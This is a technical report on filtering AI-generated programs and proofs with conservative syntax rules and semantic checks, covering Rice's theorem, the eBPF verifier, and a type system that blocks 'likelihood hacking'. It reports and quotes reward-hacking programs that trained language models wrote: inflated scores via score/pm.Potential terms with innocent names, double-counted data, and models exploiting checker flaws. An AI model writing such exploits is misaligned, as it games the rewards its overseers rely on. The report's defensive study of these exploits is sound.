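# Conservative syntactic rules and semantic verification for filtering AI-generated programs and proofs

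## Form, behaviour and the two kinds of checking error

Filtering AI-generated programs and proofs means automatically deciding which to keep and which to discard. In this report, the generator is the language model, and an artifact is anything it writes that a machine can check, such as a program, a mathematical proof or a statistical model written as code. The checker is the software that accepts or rejects each artifact. Some checkers screen artifacts before they reach users, while others are used in training, where the model is rewarded for each accepted artifact, which influences what it writes later.

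A checker can judge an artifact by its form or its behaviour. A syntactic rule uses only the text or structure, for instance by rejecting any program that contains a loop. A semantic check examines what the artifact does or means, by running the program, measuring it, or analysing what it could do. Kalhauge, in *Introduction*, the opening notes of a course on program analysis, describes syntax as the tree that a parser builds from the text, and semantics as the set of all traces, where a trace is a sequence of states that a run can pass through. Much of the difficulty with semantic checks arises because the set of traces is often infinite, while the tree is finite.

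Whether a verdict is right depends on a specification, the formal or executable statement of what the artifact should do. Given a specification, every verdict falls into one of four cases.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good artifact | right acceptance | false rejection |
| Bad artifact | false acceptance | right rejection |

A checker is sound if it makes no false acceptances, meaning that everything it accepts has the wanted property. It is complete if it makes no false rejections, meaning that it accepts everything that has the property. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Both terms are relative to a property, so a checker that is sound for "never crashes" may still accept programs that give wrong answers.

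The phrase "false positive" means a false rejection in static analysis, which examines what programs can do without running them, but a false acceptance in papers on training rewards. A static analysis tool outputs warnings, so a false positive is a warning about a good program. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) use the term this way in *Static Program Analysis*. In papers on training rewards, the positive verdict is the reward, so Gupta and Joshi (2026) define a false positive as a reward for a wrong response in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in training. "Sound" also has two meanings. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people call a verification tool sound when it misses no errors, but call a testing tool sound when every error it reports is genuine. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid the ambiguity because each describes what happened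 to the artifact.

### Rice's theorem

The ideal checker would be sound, complete and certain to finish. No such checker can exist for behavioural properties of programs in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, such as Python or C. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for sets of numbers that a computation can list. Applied to programs, the theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of form, such as whether a program's text contains a loop.

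The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose a program, called a decider, could determine for every program whether that program eventually stops. Then someone could write a second program that runs the decider on its own code, runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such decider exists.

Møller and Schwartzbach carry this over to a different property, whether a variable x always has the same value. Take any program T and write a new one that sets x to 17, runs T, and then sets x to 18. In the new program x stays at 17 exactly when T never stops. A perfect checker for constant variables would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The trick generalises. Pick a program G that has the property in question, and put T in front of it, so that G starts only once T has finished. If a program that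 runs forever lacks the property, the combination has it exactly when T stops. (If a program that runs forever has the property, the argument works on the opposite property.)

Rice's theorem still allows any particular program to be checked. Rice wrote that there is no "effective general method", but that special methods for particular functions will exist. The obstacle remains even without endless loops. Rice showed that the result survives a restriction to functions that always return a value, and Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no analyser can decide whether a program may fail, even if it only has to handle programs that always halt. Their smallest example, which has no loop, reads three integers and prints whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether it could ever print "true" was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when more than a million hours of computing settled it.

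### What checkers give up

Something has to go, and designers have three usual choices about what.

One option is to restrict the language. The theorem applies to Turing-complete languages, and in a more limited language a property may become decidable, or every program may have it by construction. The restriction also excludes every good program that needs a construct the language lacks.

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and looking at the results. A failed test is conclusive, but a passed one covers only the inputs somebody tried, so testing is unsound. Møller and Schwartzbach give a short C program full of memory errors that tests reveal only if one of them starts the program with exactly 42 arguments. The standard compiler warnings do not find the errors either.

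A checker can also be allowed to return "don't know". Møller and Schwartzbach draw such an analyser with two outputs, "yes, definitely!" and "maybe, don't know". A filter that rejects the maybes stays sound but loses some good work, while one that accepts them loses the guarantee. An analyser that always answers "maybe" is never wrong but is useless, so the engineering task is to answer "yes" more often. A separate set of lecture notes, also called *Static Program Analysis* and based on Tom Reps's teaching, gives a small example of lost precision. An analysis that keeps only the sign of each number is given x + (−x), with x positive. The sum is always zero, but the analysis returns "unknown" because a positive plus a negative can have any sign, and the signs alone don't show that both terms come from the same x.

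Static analysis is not necessarily sound. Møller and Schwartzbach note that modern analysers for real languages often sacrifice soundness for precision and speed.

### Conservative rules and pattern bans

Rules about form come in two sorts that look alike but offer very different assurances. One sort is the conservative rule, a syntactic rule that accepts only forms proved to have the wanted property. Consider a rule that accepts only whole numbers and sums of smaller accepted programs, such as 2 + (3 + 5). Every accepted program can be proved to stop, because a number is already finished and a sum finishes once its two parts have. None can delete a file. Checking whether a text follows the rule takes one pass over its characters. The rule rejects 2 × 3, which is harmless, because it doesn't allow multiplication. It guarantees only what the proof covers, so if the task was to add up an invoice,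 an accepted program such as 2 + 2 may still be the wrong sum.

A filter for the full Python language could reject any program that contains the word "delete". This is a pattern ban, a list of forbidden words or constructs with no proof that the remaining programs are good. It rejects a harmless program that prints "nothing to delete" but accepts one that calls os.remove, the usual Python function for deleting a file. Adding "remove" to the list would catch that call but reject more harmless programs, and a program could still avoid the ban by assembling a function's name from fragments while it runs. The ban makes both kinds of error, and the only evidence for it is that nobody has found another way around it yet.

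A conservative rule can allow programs that do more than a calculator can. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) proves such a rule for a language of statistical models.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

The best-known conservative check on code from outside is probably Linux's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the running kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or schedule work, for example. A bug in such a program can crash the whole machine, so the kernel runs the verifier before it lets the program in. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the verifier is meant to ensure, including that a program accesses only memory it may use, releases the locks it takes, and terminates.

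The eBPF verifier works in two passes. The first applies syntactic rules to the program's structure. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), it rejects unreachable instructions, unbounded loops and jumps out of bounds, along with any program longer than 4,096 instructions from an ordinary user or a million from a privileged one. The second pass is a semantic check that simulates execution and rejects the program if the analysis is inconclusive. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, it follows the possible paths from the first instruction and skips one only where an already accepted state covers it. It tracks ranges instead of actual values, so after a test for "greater than 8", the value is at least 9 on one branch and at most 8 on the other.

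*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that its verifier rejects. The program writes some data at the start of an 800-byte buffer, gets back the number of bytes written, u, and then writes at most 800 − u more bytes starting at position u. The second write can never go past byte 800, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But, as with x + (−x), the verifier tracks a separate range for each quantity, 0 to 800 for u and 0 to 800 for 800 − u. Adding the ranges gives 0 to 1,600, which extends past the end of the buffer, so the verifier rejects the program.

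Other rejections have less to do with arithmetic. In *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), the stock verifier rejected all five safe test programs, each with an unsafe step on a path that can never run. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct C program of two short functions that the verifier rejects because of how the compiler translated it with optimisation off.

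Jia and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, developers broke up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits, and in 22 they got the compiler to produce code the verifier would accept. One caching program that needed two parts in principle was split into seven. These counts don't give a rate of false rejection, because the search selected failures and did not count the safe programs accepted without changes. They do show that developers, rather than the kernel, bear the considerable burden of the verifier's caution.

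Making the verifier more precise can enlarge the trusted base, the code and assumptions that must be right for an acceptance to mean anything. Sun (2025) proposes a kernel patch, *bpf*, in which a solver outside the kernel searches for a proof whenever the verifier gets stuck, and a checker inside the kernel confirms it. With the patch, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed, but the checker adds about 5,000 lines to the trusted base. A sound algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker, including proof steps that it accepted without checking. They also forged certificates that would let unsafe programs past a safety check. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that any logical bug in the original verifier can also let unsafe programs through, and that its size and constant revision make it increasingly hard to keep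 correct.

### When the author trains on the verdicts

The eBPF developers also rewrote their code until the checker accepted it. But they needed a particular program to work, so a rewrite that passed and did nothing useful would not have helped them. Jia and colleagues add that in practice eBPF programs now come from administrators with full privileges, and the verifier is meant to catch their mistakes rather than stop malicious authors. With authors like these, a tester can count the errors of each kind in a sample of programs and expect similar numbers next month.

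Checking errors have a different effect when the checker's verdicts are used to train the generator. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to improve models at mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to a problem, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, with a fixed checker, the objective is the probability of acceptance, so an accepted error counts exactly as much as an accepted correct answer. Suppose the checker accepts half of a model's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so that 45% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% but half of the accepted answers are now wrong, the reward has risen while the share of correct answers has fallen to 40%. Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot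 be detected from even a complete record of the training run, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting it requires some independent information about correctness.

This makes the pattern of a checker's errors more important than their number. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which mostly slow learning, from false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. They report an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker for some arithmetic tasks was deliberately flawed so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A flaw does not always lead to collapse, however, since the model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Models can also learn to avoid false rejections. One model trained with a checker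 that rejected English learned to answer in Chinese.

Almost all the error rates in that survey were measured on a fixed set of outputs, and training moves the model away from that set. A soundness proof still applies after training because it covers every artifact the checker could accept, as long as the trusted base holds and the proved property is the one that matters. A stricter checker is therefore more worthwhile when the model is still being trained. Karwowski and colleagues consider permissive modelling languages appropriate for people who can be trusted with them, since a human scientist would not write a model that scores well by breaking the rules of probability. A generator rewarded for the score has an incentive to write such a model.

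## A syntax rule that guarantees behaviour: the safe language for probabilistic programs

*Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* (Staton, 2025) defines probabilistic programming as writing statistical models as programs. The program describes how the data might have come about, including quantities that can't be observed, such as the true infection rate in an epidemic. Separate software, called an inference engine, then works out what the data imply about those quantities. Two widely used tools are Stan, a standalone language, and PyMC, a Python library.

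### Sample, observe and score

A model of one coin flip takes three lines. The datum y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

```
p ← sample(uniform(0, 1))
observe(y, bernoulli(p))
return p
```

The first line draws the coin's unknown bias p, the probability of heads, at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each run of the program has a weight that starts at 1, and `observe` on the second line multiplies it by the probability that the distribution gives to the datum. After a head, a run that drew p = 0.9 has weight 0.9 and a run that drew p = 0.2 has weight 0.2, so high values of p count for more.

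Most languages also have a third instruction, `score`, which multiplies the weight by any chosen number. Engines store the natural logarithm of the weight, so `score(t)` adds t to the logarithm. PyMC calls it `pm.Potential` and Stan writes it `target +=`. Statisticians use it for good reasons, such as encoding expert knowledge or building a distribution that the language lacks.

Averaging the weight over all the random draws gives the marginal likelihood, Z(y). This is the probability that the whole model gives to the datum before anyone knows p. For the coin, Z(1) is the integral of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/2, and Z(0) is also 1/2. For continuous data, Z(y) is a probability density, which can exceed 1. Statisticians compare models by Z because a model with a higher Z predicted the data better.

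That makes log Z(y) a natural reward for a generator that writes models. In the set-up that Karwowski and colleagues formalise, the generator receives example data and writes a program. A trusted evaluator then computes log Z on data the generator has not seen, but it can get this score only by running the untrusted program.

### Likelihood hacking

Let M be the total mass, the sum of Z(y) over all possible data, or the integral if the data are continuous. For the coin, M = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Every valid probability model has M = 1, so it can raise the probability of one outcome only by lowering that of others. If a program has any other M, its Z(y) isn't a probability, and Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking. When they trained a language model on the reward, it began writing such programs within a few steps.

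The simplest hack is to add `score(log 2)` to the coin program. This doubles every weight, so Z(0) = Z(1) = 1 and M = 2. The model describes the coin no better than before, but its score rises by log 2, about 0.69, whatever the data.

Observing the same datum twice also changes M, and can raise or lower the score. If the coin program repeats its `observe` line, a head multiplies the weight by p twice. Z(1) becomes the integral of p², which is 1/3, and Z(0) is also 1/3, so M = 2/3. The score falls in this case because a probability is at most 1, so multiplying by it again can't increase the weight.

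Densities can be larger than 1. Take a Gaussian (bell curve) with fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ, and observe y from it twice. The weight is the square of the density:

Z(y) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(y − μ)² / σ²)

The integral of the exponential is σ√π, so M = σ√π / 2πσ² = 1 / (2σ√π). This is 0.28 at σ = 1 and 2.8 at σ = 0.1. Counting the density twice gives a larger value than counting it once only where the density is above 1. At σ = 1 this never happens, because the density peaks at 0.4. At σ = 0.1 the peak is 4.0, and the density is above 1 for any y within about 0.17 of the mean. Whether the trick works can therefore depend on the units. A spread of 0.1 metres gives M = 2.8, but the same spread expressed as 100 millimetres gives M = 0.0028.

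The formal definition also counts M below 1 as likelihood hacking, even though it usually lowers the generator's reward. The definition covers programs with inputs that they don't have to predict, such as x in a regression of y on x. For these programs, M must equal 1 for every value of the inputs. Karwowski and colleagues chose this strict form because a trained generator could steer towards a single input value for which M isn't 1.

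Some hacks look like ordinary modelling. One of the paper's examples is a regression that draws a slope β from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, observes y once, and then runs `score(log(1 + exp(−10(|β| − 5))))`. The last line adds 50 at β = 0 and almost nothing beyond ±5, though a reader might take it for a gentle penalty on slopes beyond ±5. Averaged over the slopes the program draws, it brings M to about 4 × 10²⁰.

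### Three restrictions

Karwowski and colleagues start from a small idealised language that allows all of these programs, then define a safe language inside it by imposing three restrictions.

**A program must observe each datum exactly once.** A datum may appear only as the first argument of an `observe`, which returns the observed value as an ordinary variable that later lines can use freely. This rule blocks double counting and two cruder tricks. One is to never observe the coin flip, which leaves the weight at 1 for both outcomes, so M = 2. The other is to use the datum in its own prediction, as in `observe(y, bernoulli(y))`, which gives probability 1 to whichever outcome occurred, so again M = 2. With continuous data, the second trick makes M infinite, because `observe(y, gauss(y, 0.01))` gives a density of about 40 at every y.

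The safe language has no `score` instruction, which rules out the added log 2 and the disguised penalty on slopes. Only `observe` can change the weight.

**The safe language forbids adding densities.** The larger language lets a program observe y from the sum of two densities, but the area under the sum of two Gaussian densities is 2. The safe language still allows weighted mixtures, such as 30% of one Gaussian and 70% of another, because their area is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. In real languages, the equivalent restriction excludes custom densities that nobody has shown to integrate to 1.

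The restrictions reject some honest programs. Adding `score(log 2)` and then `score(−log 2)` leaves M at 1, but the rule rejects the program at the first `score`. A checker would have to reason about values as well as form to recognise that the two cancel. Finding out how often honest models written by people break the restrictions requires looking at real languages such as Stan.

### The typing rules

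A checker enforces the restrictions with typing rules, which state how to build an acceptable program out of acceptable parts. The rules keep two lists. Γ holds ordinary values, such as the regression input x or a slope the program has already drawn. Δ holds the data that the program still has to observe. The statement

Γ; Δ ⊢ p : P(T)

means that p is an acceptable program that uses the ordinary values in Γ, observes exactly the data in Δ, and returns a random result of type T, such as a real number.

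The rule for `observe` is:

If Γ ⊢ D : Prob(T), then Γ; y : T ⊢ observe(y, D) : P(T).

The first half requires D to be a proper probability distribution built from Γ alone, without Δ, so D can't refer to the datum and `observe(y, gauss(y, 0.01))` fails. In the second half, the data list contains only y.

A `let` runs one program, names its result, and runs a second program that may use it:

If Γ; Δ₁ ⊢ p₁ : P(U) and Γ, v : U; Δ₂ ⊢ p₂ : P(T), then Γ; Δ₁ ⊔ Δ₂ ⊢ let v ← p₁ in p₂ : P(T).

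The symbol ⊔ joins two lists that have nothing in common. The data therefore go either to p₁ or to p₂, never to both, which is how the checker rejects a second observation of y. Nor can a datum go unused, because the rules for `sample` and `return` require an empty data list, so every datum has to end up in some `observe`. The result v joins Γ, the list of ordinary values. Consider a regression in which x is itself a noisy measurement that the model must explain:

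```
β ← sample(gauss(0, 1))
v ← observe(x, gauss(0, 1))
observe(y, gauss(β·v, 1))
return β
```

The third line uses x to predict y, which is allowed because the program has already observed x.

For conditionals, the rule is:

If Γ; Δ₀ ⊢ p₀ : P(2), Γ; Δ ⊢ p₁ : P(T) and Γ; Δ ⊢ p₂ : P(T), then Γ; Δ₀ ⊔ Δ ⊢ if p₀ then p₁ else p₂ : P(T).

Here 2 is the type with two values, yes and no. The condition p₀ has its own data, and both branches must observe the same remaining data. Suppose a program flipped its own fair coin and observed a binary value y only on heads. The heads branch would have mass 1 and the tails branch mass 2, because an unobserved y has weight 1 for each of its two values, so the average would be M = 1.5. A program that observes y from a narrow Gaussian on heads and from a wide one on tails is fine, since each branch has mass 1.

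The checker walks through a program's syntax tree once and applies the rule for each instruction, without sampling or computing integrals. Checking is easier because the language has no loops or recursion. Karwowski and colleagues note that recursion might make tracking the use of each datum undecidable.

### Why every accepted program has M = 1

By the soundness theorem, if the typing rules accept p, then M = 1 for every value of the ordinary inputs. The proof is by induction on the structure of the program, like the argument that evaluating a sum finishes once its two parts have been evaluated. The smallest programs have M = 1, and each way of combining programs preserves this.

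The proof relies on every distribution in the safe language having total mass 1. Gaussians and coin flips do by definition when their parameters are valid. The idealised language ensures this by replacing any non-positive standard deviation with 1 and clipping probabilities to the range from 0 to 1. A mixture of two such distributions with weights w and 1 − w has mass w + (1 − w) = 1.

Each of the smallest programs is one of three instructions. A `return` involves no data and has weight 1. A `sample` also involves no data, and its mass is that of its distribution, which is 1. For `observe(y, D)`, Z(y) is the density of D at y, which integrates to 1 over y. This last step requires D to stay fixed as y varies, which is why the rule doesn't allow the datum to appear in D.

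The main case is `let v ← p₁ in p₂`. Write y₁ for the data that p₁ observes and y₂ for the data that p₂ observes. Running p₁ on y₁ spreads some weight over its possible results u. Call this spread μ, remembering that it depends on y₁. Its total is Z₁(y₁), the marginal likelihood that p₁ reports. The second program starts from u and reports Z₂(u, y₂), so the combination reports the average of Z₂ over the results of p₁:

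Z(y₁, y₂) = ∫ Z₂(u, y₂) μ(du)

To get M, integrate over all the data:

M = ∫ ∫ [ ∫ Z₂(u, y₂) μ(du) ] dy₂ dy₁

Now exchange the two inner integrals, so that the one over y₂ comes first:

M = ∫ [ ∫ ( ∫ Z₂(u, y₂) dy₂ ) μ(du) ] dy₁

The integral in round brackets is the total mass of p₂ when it starts from a fixed u. By the induction hypothesis, it equals 1 for every u. Integrating 1 against μ then gives the total mass of μ, which is Z₁(y₁). So M = ∫ Z₁(y₁) dy₁, which equals 1 by the induction hypothesis for p₁.

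In the regression with a noisy x, this means fixing x and integrating over y first. The Gaussian for y integrates to 1 whatever its centre, which leaves only the Gaussian for x, and that also integrates to 1. If p₁ and p₂ could share a datum, the argument would fail at the exchange. Varying y for the second program would also change μ, so μ could not stay fixed during the integration over y. The integral would then be of the squared density, as in the double-counted Gaussian.

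The exchange needs a justification because changing the order of integration can change the answer. For example, let a function of two numbers a and b between 0 and 1 equal 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise. Suppose we measure sets of a by their length and sets of b by counting their points. Summing over b first gives 1 for each a, and integrating over a then gives 1. Integrating over a first gives 0 for each b, because a single point has no length, and summing over b then gives 0. Tonelli's theorem allows the exchange for functions that are never negative if both measures are σ-finite, meaning that countably many pieces of finite size cover the whole space. Counting points in the interval from 0 to 1 violates this condition.

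The spread μ of a probabilistic program can also fail to be σ-finite, but it is always s-finite, a weaker condition meaning that μ is a sum of countably many measures, each with a finite total. Staton (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, argues that s-finite measures are a good foundation for the meaning of probabilistic programs. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every program in their language produces an s-finite measure. A version of Tonelli's theorem allows the order of integration to be exchanged when one measure is s-finite and the other is σ-finite. The measure on the data is σ-finite, so the exchange is valid.

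The last case is the conditional. For given data y₀, the condition p₀ puts weight a on "yes" and b on "no", so the whole program has marginal likelihood a·Z₁(y) + b·Z₂(y). Z₁ and Z₂ each integrate to 1 over y, which leaves a + b. This is the marginal likelihood of p₀, which integrates to 1 over y₀.

The proof does not depend on who wrote the program, how many attempts they made or what example data they saw. Karwowski and colleagues therefore get a guarantee against any attacker, including a generator in training.

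### What the guarantee does for the reward

Suppose the real data have density h, and let q be the density that an honest program reports. The program's expected score is the average of log q(y) over the real data, and it splits into two parts:

E[log q(y)] = ∫ h(y) log h(y) dy − KL(h ‖ q)

The first part depends only on the data, so the generator can't affect it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from h. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. So among honest programs, a higher expected score means a smaller divergence from the truth, and the best possible program is the true distribution.

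A short calculation shows how hacking spoils this. If a program has a finite mass M, divide Z by M to get a proper density q. The expected score becomes

E[log Z(y)] = ∫ h(y) log h(y) dy − KL(h ‖ q) + log M

The generator can now raise its reward by improving the fit or by raising M. The gain from improving the fit is limited because the divergence can't go below zero, but log M has no upper bound.

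For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the true model has an expected score of −0.33. A model that treats the coin as fair scores −0.69, and the gap of 0.37 is its KL divergence. Adding `score(log 2)` to the fair-coin model raises its score to exactly 0 on every flip, which is higher than the true model's expected score. In the double-counting example, if the data come from the Gaussian with σ = 0.1, counting it twice makes the implied curve too narrow. The resulting divergence lowers the expected score by 0.15, but log M adds 1.04, so the hack scores 0.88 higher than the true model.

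The argument applies to the average over the real distribution, so the evaluator scores programs on data the generator has not seen. Normalisation does not prevent memorising. If a generator knew that the flip it would be scored on was a head, it could write `observe(y, bernoulli(1))`. That program has M = 1 and a perfect score, but it is useless as a model of the coin.

### Outside the theorem

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. One of the safe example programs in the paper by Karwowski and colleagues turns a Gaussian draw β into a probability with the formula e^β / (1 + e^β). In standard double precision, e^β overflows to infinity once β passes about 709, and infinity divided by infinity is "not a number". The example draws β with a standard deviation of 1, so this never happens in practice. With a standard deviation of 1,000, which the typing rules also accept,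 about a quarter of the draws would overflow. The score would then depend on how the engine treats invalid numbers, which the proof does not cover.

The inference engine is also part of the trusted base. It has to estimate Z, because for most models this integral has no formula. A program whose data density is proper can still get a score that is too high if its integral is hard to estimate, and training a generator on the estimate rewards it for producing such programs. Karwowski and colleagues use "evaluator hacking" to mean gaming the reward while leaving the data density proper. A syntax rule cannot detect this, because the error is in the estimate of Z.

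Someone also has to specify which variables are data. In a regression, the program may use the inputs x in any way, and the theorem guarantees M = 1 for each fixed x. If an input column contains a copy of y, the program can centre a very narrow Gaussian on that column and score extremely well without breaking any rule or changing M.

A subtler gap affects rounded data. The safe language accepts a program that draws β from a Gaussian around 0 and then observes y from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation |β|. Its total mass is 1, but Z(0) is infinite because draws of β close to 0 give enormous densities at y = 0. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that safe programs can have an infinite Z, but set the problem aside because it can occur only on a set of data with probability zero. This is right for continuous data, and the KL argument also assumes that the data have a density. But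 recorded measurements are rounded, and a rain gauge reads exactly 0.0 on many days. On such data a safe program can get an unlimited score from a spike at zero, so an evaluator should treat rounded values as discrete.

Finally, an honest model can still fit the data badly. A Poisson distribution, the usual first choice for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. If the real counts vary much more than that, the model will be too confident, even though its probabilities sum to 1. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) reports that, depending on the setting, 15–47% of the runnable probabilistic programs that language models wrote from scratch were statistically misspecified, and that unit tests caught none of them. Feedback about calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match the data, helped the generators repair such programs and raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 33% to 92%.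 Feedback from unit tests was worse than no feedback, apparently because the generator treated a passing test as a sign that nothing needed fixing.

A reward based on log Z penalises misspecification through the KL term, but it only ranks the generated programs against each other, so the best of them may still fit poorly.

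## Testing numerically whether a program's probabilities sum to one

The typing rules reject a program that adds log 2 to its score and later subtracts it, even though its total mass M is exactly 1. A semantic check avoids this error by estimating M and rejecting a program only if the estimate is too far from 1, which indicates likelihood hacking. The check needs no list of permitted constructs, so it also works on PyMC, where a program can contain any Python code. However, M is difficult to estimate because it is a sum or integral over all possible data.

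### Adding up eight data sets

Karwowski and colleagues used a problem with few enough possible data sets to check them all. The data are three coin flips, so there are 2³ = 8 possible data sets, from 000 to 111. The checker runs the program on each one, estimates Z, and adds up the eight estimates.

In the honest coin model, the bias p is uniform between 0 and 1. Z is 1/4 for each of the data sets 000 and 111, and 1/12 for each of the other six. M is the sum of Z over all eight data sets, so M = 2/4 + 6/12 = 1.

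Most programs have no formula for Z. The simplest estimate draws many values of p and averages the resulting weights, but this works badly when a few draws account for most of the total weight. Sequential Monte Carlo instead brings in the data gradually. It starts with a set of random draws called particles, 500 in this experiment, and applies a small part of each particle's weight. It then copies the particles with high weights, drops those with low weights, moves the remaining particles slightly at random, and applies the next part. The product of the average weights from all the stages estimates Z.

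The checker combines the eight estimates with the log-sum-exp formula:

log M = m + log Σ exp(log Z(y) − m)

Here m is the largest of the eight values of log Z. Subtracting it first makes the largest term exp(0) = 1, so the sum can't overflow even when log Z is in the thousands.

The checker flags a program if |log M| exceeds 0.05, which means M is above 1.051 or below 0.951. This tolerance allows for noise in the estimates. For the honest coin, plain averages over 500 draws would give M with a standard error of about 0.019, so an honest program would cross the threshold a little under 1% of the time. False alarms seem to be rarer in practice, since the check flagged none of 638 programs sampled from training runs that had an additional filter.

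### A free test for discrete data

With discrete data, a positive reward proves that the program is hacking, if the estimate is accurate. The reward is log Z(y), and M is the sum of the Z(y) terms, none of which can be negative. If M = 1, no single Z(y) can exceed 1, so log Z(y) can't be positive. This check needs no extra computation because the evaluator already computes the reward.

A program that fails the test has probabilities that don't sum to one, but a program can pass and still have this fault. During training, one program added log(d + 1), where d is the number of flips. With three flips this is log 4, or 1.39 nats (units of natural logarithm), but the reward was still −0.51. Another program used the flips to compute their own probabilities. An exact calculation gives Z = 1 for any data set it receives, so its reward is 0 and it passes the free test, although enumeration gives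 M = 8.

For continuous data the test doesn't work at all, because an honest density can exceed 1.

### Continuous data

Karwowski and colleagues also ran a regression experiment, in which a model wrote Stan programs to predict y from x with a single unknown slope β. Integrating over all the data points at once would be very expensive, so they took one new point at a time. The program's predictive density for a new point is

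q(y | x) = Z(training data and (x, y)) / Z(training data)

and the mass to check is the integral of q over y.

The computation uses quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum over chosen points. The inner sum adds up the program's values at evenly spaced values of β, with y fixed, to get Z. The outer sum repeats this for several values of y, using Gauss–Hermite quadrature, whose points and weights suit bell-shaped functions.

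The reward was the average of log q over eight held-out points. Because q is a ratio, a single `score(log 2)` cancels out and does not change the reward. The quadrature doesn't detect it either, although M for the whole data set is 2. A bonus for every data point does not cancel, so it changes both the reward and the quadrature result.

Quadrature can also miss an infinite integral. If q keeps growing as y moves away from zero, the integral is infinite, but a sum over a few values of y is still finite. A tail diagnostic therefore flags any program whose predictive density does not fall at large positive or negative y. Karwowski and colleagues report that this happened very rarely.

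The most extreme program they describe has two working lines:

```
residual = y - beta * X;
target += sum(residual.^2);
```

A Gaussian model with standard deviation 1 subtracts half of each squared residual from the score. This program adds the full squared residual, so worse predictions score higher. It scored 1841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. Even the true model would average only about −2.25 with the noise used in the experiment. The integral over β is also infinite, and the score is finite only because the evaluator's grid covers a limited range of β values.

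### What two training runs produced

In the coin experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, to write PyMC programs. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the model more likely to write programs that score better than others for the same prompt. They requested 800 programs per step, 160 for each of five prompts. The reward was log Z on the training flips, capped at 20 nats to keep training stable.

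| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with `pm.Potential` | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with positive reward | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| Programs at the 20-nat cap | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share flagged in a periodic sample | 12.5% | 20% |

The outliers scored between 7 and 20 nats. A score of 20 corresponds to a Z of about 485 million, but Z can't exceed 1 for a program with properly normalized probabilities. Every program above 3 nats used `pm.Potential`, PyMC's version of `score`, to raise its total. The added terms often had names that made them look legitimate. For example, one called "bias_prior" was −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶), which adds 6.9 nats at p = 0.5 and 69 nats at p = 0.001.

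Every five steps, the researchers ran the eight-way check on a sample of 5 to 10 programs. By step 5 it had flagged one program out of eight in each run. The percentages in the last row of the table come from samples of this size, so they are imprecise estimates of how common hacking was. One in eight is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 53%. Pooling the samples from six unfiltered runs on the three-flip task gives a steadier estimate of 1.1% (11 flagged programs out of 961).

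For comparison, Karwowski and colleagues sampled 200 programs from each of seven untrained models and found exploits in 11 of the 1,400 (0.79%). They detected exploits with a heuristic classifier instead of the eight-way check, and the 1,400 programs include some that did not compile. Qwen3-4B was not among the seven models. The gap between 0.79% and 1.1% is therefore weak evidence that training made hacking more common.

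Some of the exploits appeared almost immediately. One program in the batch labelled step 0 scored 7.62 nats, which suggests that the language model could write such programs before training had changed it. The runs show that a few hundred samples are enough to produce programs with rewards no honest model can reach, and GRPO then reinforces those programs.

The regression experiment used a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and 200 training steps. Hacks appeared throughout training, but the model never converged on them. The share of prompt groups containing a hack trended upward, though the trend's 95% confidence interval just included zero. The outputs became repetitive, until only about 5% of the programs were distinct. The hacks were partly prompted, since one of the system prompts contained an example program that scored the data twice.

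### The audit of 108 programs

A positive reward proves hacking only if the estimate of Z is right. Karwowski and colleagues therefore audited 108 programs with positive rewards: the 106 in the table, plus one from the interrupted final step of each run. They confirmed hacking in 86, either directly or through a lower bound on M. A lower bound is enough because the terms can't be negative, so if part of the sum exceeds 1, the whole sum does too.

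The numerical test did not resolve the other 22 programs. Some may be legitimate programs whose estimates came out well by chance, and others may be hacks whose integrals are too hard to compute. A filter still has to accept or reject each one, and the numerical results alone are not enough to decide.

### What the numerical check misses

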